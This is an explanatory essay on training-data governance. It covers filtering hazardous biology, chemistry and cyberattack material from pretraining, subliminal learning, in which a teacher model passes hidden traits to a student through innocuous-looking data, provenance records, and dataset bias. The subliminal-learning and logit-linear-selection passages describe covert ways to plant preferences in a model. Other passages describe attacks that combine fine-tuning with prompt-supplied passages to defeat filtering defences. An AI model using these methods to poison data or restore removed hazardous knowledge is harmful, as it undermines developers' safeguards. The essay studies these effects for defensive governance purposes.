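No organization keeps a hash list of dangerous facts, so developers have to judge what each document contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep them ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. A language model extracted a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any training document with at least two of these terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining data. For the last stage of training, the team also tried a milder version, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them.

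The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and they lost no measurable general ability. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, over ten times longer than the effect of safeguards added after training. This durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

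However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A model with web search could therefore look up what its developer had removed from the training data. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, made it harder for the models to use information supplied this way. No combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put a dangerous passage in the prompt.

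Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction in accuracy above chance, but even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge.

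Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still fail in use. Their highest-scoring classifier was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model. When they added it to their filter as a second check, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering. One possible reason is that the test documents, which an AI model had written, were too unlike real training data.

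Filtering whole documents also discards useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which was too small for tests of real weapons knowledge, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, and the researchers either ignored those tokens when updating the model or replaced them with a placeholder.

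With token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in English documents, so short passages can matter. A token-level filter could remove marlow77's comment and leave the recipe, whereas a document-level filter has to keep or remove both.

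The most prominent commercial example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

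Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. K3 had probably learned a lot about software flaws in pretraining, and general programming practice may have supplied much of the rest. In that case, nobody could trace the skill to a particular set of hacking documents. The cuts also do little to stop an attacker who can switch models, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

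### Would source labels do as well?

These teams all filtered by content. Filtering by source label would take less computation, because software could read the label without analysing the text. O'Brien and colleagues found that most of the documents removed from the last stage of training came from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, or from a general web crawl. This suggests that a rule against Semantic Scholar would catch many of the hazardous papers, but it would also remove every harmless paper there and miss hazardous documents from the open web.

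They also published random samples of the documents that the milder filter removed. The table shows how the Semantic Scholar rule applies to five of these.

| Removed document | Source | Hazardous? | Rule against Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease | Semantic Scholar | Probably not | Removes it |
| Article on immune cells and lung transplants | Web crawl | Probably not | Keeps it |
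| News report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic | Web crawl | No | Keeps it |
| Page about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid | Wikipedia | No | Keeps it |
| Question about making software hard to reverse-engineer | StackExchange | No | Keeps it |

A source label would have saved four of the five documents from the content filter, so it would be a useful second check. Using it as the only check would be dangerous, because a hazardous method copied from a paper into a forum post would pass under the forum's label. An open licence would not show whether a document is hazardous either, as the Common Pile's biomedical papers illustrate.

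More detailed labels would be more useful. If a developer recorded each paper's journal and field, it could run a compute-intensive classifier on virology and a less intensive one on recipes.

Neither labels nor classifiers deal well with facts that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose three papers each describe a routine laboratory step, and the danger comes from doing all three in order. Each paper would pass any reasonable filter. Removing all three would deprive other users of useful science, and a capable model might still work out the missing steps from general knowledge. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how precisely filtering can target harmful information.

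Records of what a filter removed pose the same problem as the LAION links. O'Brien and colleagues did not release their filtered-out documents, and they redacted the criteria for hazardous text from the prompts they published. They suggest that good fine-tuning data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. A public list of removed papers would save an attacker much of that work. Publishing only hashes would not hide the list, because anyone could hash every paper in Semantic Scholar and look for matches. A developer could safely give such a list only to a regulator or a few trusted researchers.

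Companies disclose very little about how they filter training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no company had given precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked.

Filtering may also be less effective against bad attitudes than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a precise fact, but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anything.

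### Traits hidden in synthetic data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection with the trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
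2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. They tell it nothing about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often chooses the owl.

The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its parameters move in the same direction as the teacher's, and it acquires the preference too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much of the signal was in the numbers' frequencies by replacing the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small open models, and 5–36% in small OLMo models.

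Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model. Tang and colleagues found that the effect can occur without a shared base model, but is much weaker. They trained thousands of students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The last column covers only those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
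|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In larger models, the effect may not transfer between model families at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

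Skills can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary questions. A student from the same base model, fine-tuned on those answers, gained 16.8 percentage points at counting letters. The gain was 32.5 points when the researchers fine-tuned only the attention layers of both models. A student from a different base model gained nothing, although it could learn to count letters when trained on that task directly.

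The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Limiting how far fine-tuning can change a model strengthened the effect, contrary to what Feng and colleagues expected. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with all its weights updated chose the cat 3% of the time, while a student trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA chose it 87% of the time. This is a practical concern because developers often use LoRA. Adding more unique examples also strengthened the effect.

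A related effect, phantom transfer, does cross between model families. The teacher writes ordinary prose, and the researchers filter out any reference to what the teacher favours. Feng and colleagues cite later work which found that people and AI judges could often still spot traces of the preference in the filtered text. Better content filters might therefore catch phantom transfer, but they wouldn't help with lists of numbers, which contain no such traces.

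### Recording which model wrote the data

Suppose the content agency from the previous section wrote its question-and-answer pairs with a modified copy of the open model that the cooking company is fine-tuning. If the agency's copy gave careless advice about food safety, training on its pairs about soup or bread might make the chatbot do the same. A content filter would pass those pairs. If a provenance record named the agency's base model, the company could see the match and ask for pairs from a different family of models.

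The record has to include the model's instructions and any fine-tuning, as well as its name. In the owl experiment, the teacher was an ordinary model with one extra sentence in its instructions, so its name would have looked safe. Current formats require much less. In C2PA's assertion about AI models, for example, even the name is optional.

A model can also pass on a preference by selecting data that it did not write. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start with an existing dataset in which each prompt *p* has a preferred answer *r*⁺ and a rejected answer *r*⁻. They score each pair by how much a hidden instruction *s* shifts the teacher's probabilities, π, towards the preferred answer:

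*w* = [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

They keep the pairs with the highest scores and train the student on them. The student can acquire the preference in *s*, although every answer existed before the teacher processed it. Even a complete and accurate record of who wrote each answer would not reveal this bias, because it comes from the selection. Developers should therefore record which models filtered or ranked their data, and with what instructions.

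If the records are missing, a developer can examine the trained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes that LoRA made to the student's weights, without access to the training data. A developer could use this to learn that the chatbot had become careless about food safety, but not whose data was responsible.

### Governing models through their data

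Many rules for powerful AI models apply above a threshold of training compute. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set it at 10²⁶. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds miss smaller models made dangerous by their training data, and that a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models as training methods become more efficient. They argue that risk assessments should also consider the size and content of the dataset.

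Their best example of a small model beating a large one comes from image segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a picture belong to an object. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This shows that specialized training can make up for size on a narrow task, but it is weak evidence that a small model could help someone through the many different steps of making a weapon.

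Stanford and LAION both recommend that anyone who collects images from the web check them against hash lists of known abuse material. A legal requirement to do so would be easy to justify, because the check takes few resources and has a clear standard. LAION also suggests a joint initiative to give researchers access to the lists.

A duty to filter hazardous science from the training data of open-weight models would be harder to write than a rule about computing power, which is a single number that a regulator can check without reading any of the data. A rule about content needs a definition of hazardous text, and attackers could use a precise public definition to learn what to look for. Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate scientists. To avoid this for models that run on a company's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company train the model on filtered data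 and give trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive research.

Rules about training data also don't cover text a model is given after training. Gupta and colleagues count the documents a model retrieves while answering as part of its data, and the *Deep Ignorance* tests with supplied passages support this view.

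## Can provenance explain bias in a model?

Suppose a chatbot trained on Kitchen Pages hardly ever suggests a West African dish. This bias could have arisen because the crawl found few West African recipes, because a filter removed them, or because the people who labelled examples of good recipes marked down unfamiliar dishes.

These causes can also add up. If 1% of the crawled recipes are West African, and the filter keeps 20% of those but 40% of other recipes, West African recipes make up only 0.5% of the finished dataset. Fixing the filter would bring the share back to 1%, but no higher. An investigator needs counts from before and after filtering to separate the two effects, but most dataset records describe only the finished dataset.

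### Who is represented in the sources

The broadest evidence on sources comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, which also ran the licence audit. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) audited 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024 (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video). They traced each dataset by hand to its original sources through code repositories, websites and papers, and recorded where the organizations that made it are headquartered. The text datasets are all for fine-tuning, so the results don't cover pretraining corpora such as FineWeb.

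YouTube supplied 71% of the video and 69% of the speech. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied over a trillion tokens of text. AI-generated text grew fastest, from less than 0.1% as much as encyclopedia text in 2020 to 10% as much in 2024.

North American and European organizations made the datasets that hold 93% of the text tokens and about 60% of the speech and video hours. African and South American organizations accounted for less than 0.2% in each medium.

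The auditors measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If country *i* contributes an amount *x*ᵢ, and the average across *n* countries is *x̄*, the coefficient is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every country contributes equally and close to 1 if one country out of many contributes everything. For the countries of the dataset makers, it was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. None of these figures had changed significantly since 2013, although the number of countries had risen to 67. The number of languages also grew, to 608, but by most measures the data was no more evenly spread among them. New countries and languages had mostly added small amounts of data.

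The coefficients are cumulative, so older datasets could hide a recent improvement. The country figures also measure who made the datasets, not who appears in them. If a Californian laboratory published a large collection of Ghanaian recipes, the audit would count it as American.

A website's location is closer to what an investigator wants, but it can mislead too. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus built from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. In a sample of 175,000 pages, servers in the United States hosted 51.3%. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Some Nigerian sites use foreign data centres, so the real gap is probably smaller.

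### What filters remove

C4's creators discarded every page containing any word from a list of obscene and sexual terms, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues measured the list's effect by comparing C4 with a version made without it. They could not have done this by tracing C4's documents to their websites, because the removed pages were no longer in C4.

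The researchers used a classifier to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of removed pages, only about 31% were in groups of largely sexual documents, and the rest included pages on medicine, law and politics.

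Many newer filters are classifiers instead of word lists, but they raise the same concern. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. African American English appeared in only 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, a very strictly filtered corpus, compared with 0.18% in a lightly filtered one.

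Both studies used the same dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets and seems to work poorly on web pages. When three native speakers checked some of its results from C4, they found features of African American English in only 23% of the texts it had rated at least 90% likely to contain the dialect. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names. A good quality filter should remove such lists, so part of the apparent bias may come from the classifier's mistakes. The filters may still be biased, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

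Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, avoided this problem by counting mentions of people whose gender is listed in Wikidata, a public database. They applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl that each contained about 128,000 mentions. The table gives three of their results, combined across regions of origin, and the resulting share of mentions that refer to women.

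| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| C4's blocklist | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Quality, judged by similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality, judged by similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content make women's underrepresentation worse. The blocklist did lower women's share of mentions, but by only 0.3 percentage points, and the quality filters raised it by more than that. Women made up about a fifth of mentions before any filtering, so in this case the sources contributed more to the imbalance than the filters did. Part of the imbalance comes from the study's method, since Wikidata lists more men than women.

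A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports larger differences. C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sampled sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. However, the sample contained only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so the percentages can't show how often a filter would remove an ordinary sentence about either group.

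Quality filters can also favour a style of writing. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5. Across three such classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. A filter like this could reject a chatty recipe for jollof rice and accept the same recipe in encyclopedic prose.

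### Who labelled the data

FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from scores that a language model gave to sample pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to score 100 pages using the same instructions, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. The typical difference is probably smaller, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting. When a language model produces the labels, a record of the labeller's background would have to name the model and its prompt.

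Human labellers' backgrounds can affect how they label data. Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which hate-speech classifiers reproduced their annotators' stereotypes, and other work that found that what people consider harmful differs substantially between cultures and demographic groups. Deas and colleagues cite evidence that prejudice can lead people to label African American English as toxic disproportionately often.

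People with similar backgrounds can disagree too. The three annotators who checked the dialect classifier were all native speakers who had studied linguistics. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 on whether a text had features of the dialect. They scored only 0.19 on whether the text was appropriate for a model to generate, and −0.02 on whether it reinforced stereotypes.

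Data statements are meant to include annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. These three people would have had similar entries for language and training, so those entries could not explain the disagreement. A dataset should therefore also keep each annotator's individual labels. If the creators of Kitchen Pages merged three ratings of a recipe into one, nobody could later check whether raters who knew West African food had scored it higher.

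### Orr's argument about lists of contents

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that listing a dataset's contents reveals little about why they are there or how anyone could contest them. Orr sees documentation as turning improvised decisions into a tidy story after the fact. The laws in California and the EU therefore leave out the choices that determine whose data a company collects and who suffers if something goes wrong.

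C4's blocklist is a good test of this argument because some of the reasons behind it are public. Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets*, including people who had worked on C4. One said the team had used the blocklist "as is" because changing it would have meant imposing their own beliefs about what was bad. The same person thought removing the pages probably wouldn't hurt the model, since most benchmarks don't mention sex. From this, an investigator can tell that good benchmark scores were no evidence that the filter was harmless.

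But Dodge and colleagues had already found the problem without these interviews. They needed the blocklist and the discarded pages, neither of which would appear in a list of the corpus's contents. Knowing only the reasons for the filtering would not have revealed the removal rates either, since the team that filtered the corpus was trying to remove pornography, not African American English. Orr is right that a list of contents is not enough, but a record of what the filter removed was more useful for finding this bias than a record of why. Most developers no longer release their filtering scripts or results, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports on language models.

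Knowing why a dataset's sources were chosen helps more with fixing a bias than with finding it. IKEA Assembly, a dataset used to train models to recognize people's actions, overrepresents men. Its creators had wanted a balance of men and women, but they were short of time and money, so they kept all the data they had collected. Anyone could find the imbalance by counting the participants, but the reason for it suggests that a larger budget would have helped more than a reminder about diversity.

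Orr's argument is strongest for labels, because a score of 3 for "educational" means little without the instructions used to assign it. The students in the FineWeb-Edu test could repeat the language model's task only because the dataset's creators had published the prompt.

People interviewed years later may give neater reasons for their choices than they had at the time, a weakness that Orr criticizes in documentation. A developer could avoid this by recording each important choice when making it, along with the alternatives and the expected losses.

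### When a source record is enough

A source record can explain a biased output if the relevant material is almost absent from everything the model trained on. If none of the training data describes a certain Ghanaian stew, that explains why the chatbot never suggests it, and no experiment is needed. A record for Kitchen Pages alone would not be enough, because the model may have learned about the stew in pretraining.

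If the material is present, the record can only suggest a cause. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model whose base model was trained on C4. When the model had to choose between two ethnic groups, it tended to associate "Jewish" with positive descriptions and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles, at 4.5 points, and absent in articles from Al Jazeera.

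This pattern fits the theory that C4 caused the bias, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not show a causal link. The bias could also have come from the model's later training on questions and answers.

To establish the cause, someone has to change the data and retrain the model. The table shows how the cooking company could test each possible origin of its chatbot's bias.

| Possible origin | Evidence from records | Experiment |
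|---|---|---|
| Sources | Few West African sites in the crawl | Replace some other recipes with West African ones |
| Filtering | A higher removal rate for West African recipes | Restore the removed recipes |
| Labelling | No raters who know the food, or low scores from those who don't | Have people who know it relabel the examples, then retrain the filter |

In each case, the company should keep the amount of data and the training settings the same, and repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. It could start with small models to save money. It should also test combinations of changes, because restoring the filtered recipes would have little effect if the crawl had found only a few.

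The choice of comparison determines what such an experiment can show. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested for regional and cultural bias in models trained on web text chosen by an English educational filter that had been adapted to other languages. It compared them with a model trained on data from a strong multilingual filter and found that the adaptation added no bias. Since both filters selected data for quality, the result doesn't show that quality filtering itself is free of bias.

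### Demographic records and privacy

Checking for bias is easier with personal information that people may not want to share. Dodge and colleagues considered it "ethically questionable" to work out whether a page's author belonged to a minority, so they estimated dialect instead and had to rely on the weak classifier. Longpre and colleagues had incomplete information about the people behind the datasets they audited, partly for privacy reasons. A creator of MovieLens, a dataset for personal recommendations, told Orr and Crawford that the dataset's users kept asking for more details about the people in it.

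Small groups of annotators are especially easy to identify. Stranisci and colleagues describe their two annotators as a man and a woman, both linguistics students interning on the project. If a public file listed gender beside each label, anyone who knew the interns could see how each had judged sentences about race and sex work.

A developer could let annotators choose what to disclose, and could publish only group averages and store individual labels under keyed pseudonyms. For web pages, it could record the country a recipe site serves without guessing the cook's ethnicity. But averages protect annotators only if the groups are large enough. If Kitchen Pages had one West African rater, publishing an average for West African raters would reveal that person's opinions, and one person's scores would also be weak evidence of bias. Hiring more West African raters would help with both problems.
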